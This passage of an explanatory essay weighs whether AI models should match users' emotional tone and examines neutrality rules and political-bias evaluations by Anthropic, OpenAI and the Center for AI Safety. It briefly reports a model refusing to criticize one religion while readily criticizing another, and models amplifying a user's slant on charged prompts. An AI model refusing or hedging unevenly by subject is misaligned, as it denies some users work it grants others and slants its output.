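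The experiments partly support the worry about a single register, since a popular chatbot with one moral outlook could push many people the same way. But they don't show that matching is the remedy. Lyu and colleagues didn't test whether a model that matched each user's group might instead harden what its users already believe. Stray also warns against training models to have no influence. People should sometimes change their minds, and a model that could never persuade anyone would have to leave out good arguments.

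### The case for a calm tone

Others see the missing anger as a benefit. A calm reply gives an angry person information without adding to the quarrel. A model that reproduced a group's anger in millions of conversations could spread hostility. The human tweets also probably come mostly from people with strong feelings, so a model that matched them would copy a group's most agitated members.

The evidence that calm models make people calmer is weak. Hostility on r/politics fell after ChatGPT's release, but only very slightly and for uncertain reasons. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) offers a different kind of support, finding that the company's models were more likely to give one-sided coverage, state opinions as their own and amplify the user's slant when prompts were emotionally charged. The charged prompts were also more partisan than neutral ones, so the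 test can't show that emotion alone was responsible.

The best reply is that a calm tone isn't neutral, because it can suggest to someone protesting an injustice that nothing is urgent. Andrew Hall suggests in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business that people may perceive even a "just the facts" tone as bias. The article also warns that neutral models could reinforce the status quo.

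The argument for calm also doesn't justify the optimism that He and colleagues found in models' tweets about mask mandates, since optimism about a pandemic can be as jarring as rage. And a tweet can be furious about a policy without insulting anyone, but a score for anger doesn't distinguish that kind of anger from hostility.

### Letting the use decide

A third position is that no single standard suits every use. A model that simulates survey respondents should match their emotions and morals, including their anger, or it will mislead pollsters. An assistant that explains a tax form does not need to. A model that moderates content should apply a published rule, as annotators do when they follow detailed instructions instead of their own views. This position fits the list of uses given by He and colleagues, who expect matching to help in mental health support, teaching and political debate,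 and to do harm in courts, news reporting and diplomacy.

Some of their examples are doubtful. They suggest that campaigns could reduce polarization by using models that match the emotions and morals of different groups of voters, but the same ability would make propaganda more effective. Anthropic trains its models on a trait, quoted in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), that rules out rhetoric for political ads or for targeting people by ideology. In mental health, a counselor who matched a client's despair would be little help, because the client needs someone to recognize the despair and respond well to it, which is a different skill.

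A more general difficulty is that one chatbot serves all these uses, often with no indication of which one applies. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution a general system like ChatGPT should match, but they have no answer. Still, this position explains why matching seems right for a survey simulator and wrong for a court, and the other two positions don't.

### How governments and companies define neutrality

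*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that full neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, but that developers can approximate it within a single response, across all of a system's responses, or across all the models in use, some of which might lean in different directions. Official definitions of neutrality mostly concern the first two.

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 2025, covers models that federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from that December, quotes the order's two principles, which require models to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily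 see them. The order therefore permits partisan personas. It is less clear about unintended partisan leanings that a model picked up from its training text.

The memo requires agencies to write both principles into new contracts, and an acquisition letter from the Department of Energy (2026) passes this requirement on. Agencies may ask vendors for the results of bias tests, such as those with pairs of political prompts. The memo sets no passing score and doesn't mention emotional tone.

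Anthropic runs a test of this kind, in which models get 1,350 pairs of requests, such as essays for and against a policy, and another model judges whether the two responses are equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 Maverick on 66%. The grading criteria in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* cover tone, since they include "emotional resonance" among the things that make an argument persuasive. But the grader combines tone with other factors in a single judgment about which response is better, so the results can't show whether tone was equal. Anthropic also wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognize, but the test doesn't include checking this with people on each side.

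OpenAI's test uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each written from five political angles. A model grades the responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. Amplifying includes using charged language, so the test partly grades tone. Yet OpenAI says a model may mirror the user's tone as long as its reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral. Similarly, OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes tone as a setting that users can adjust without changing the facts.

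Tone and content are harder to separate than this suggests. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, point out that saying a speech was "received well" but "included several controversial claims" leaves a different impression if the two halves are swapped. Their test, from the Center for AI Safety, scores rhetoric separately from helpfulness. It gives models matching requests about opposed subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and a judge model looks for 38 rhetorical techniques, including caveats that appear on only one side. GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms when asked to criticize Christianity, but when asked to criticize Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a shorter, more careful critique.

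Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest score of the existing models for consistency of rhetoric, at 47.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 38%. Training on about 1,000 prompts raised a small Qwen model's score from 20.9% to 61.5%, so developers can reduce the inconsistency. But it isn't obvious what score they should aim for, because socialism and capitalism have different histories and a fair writer wouldn't describe them in identical terms.

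All three tests compare a model's responses with one another or with a written standard, not with text written by liberals and conservatives. A model that wrote about both sides with the same constant optimism could therefore get a perfect score for consistent rhetoric even if it didn't sound like either liberals or conservatives.
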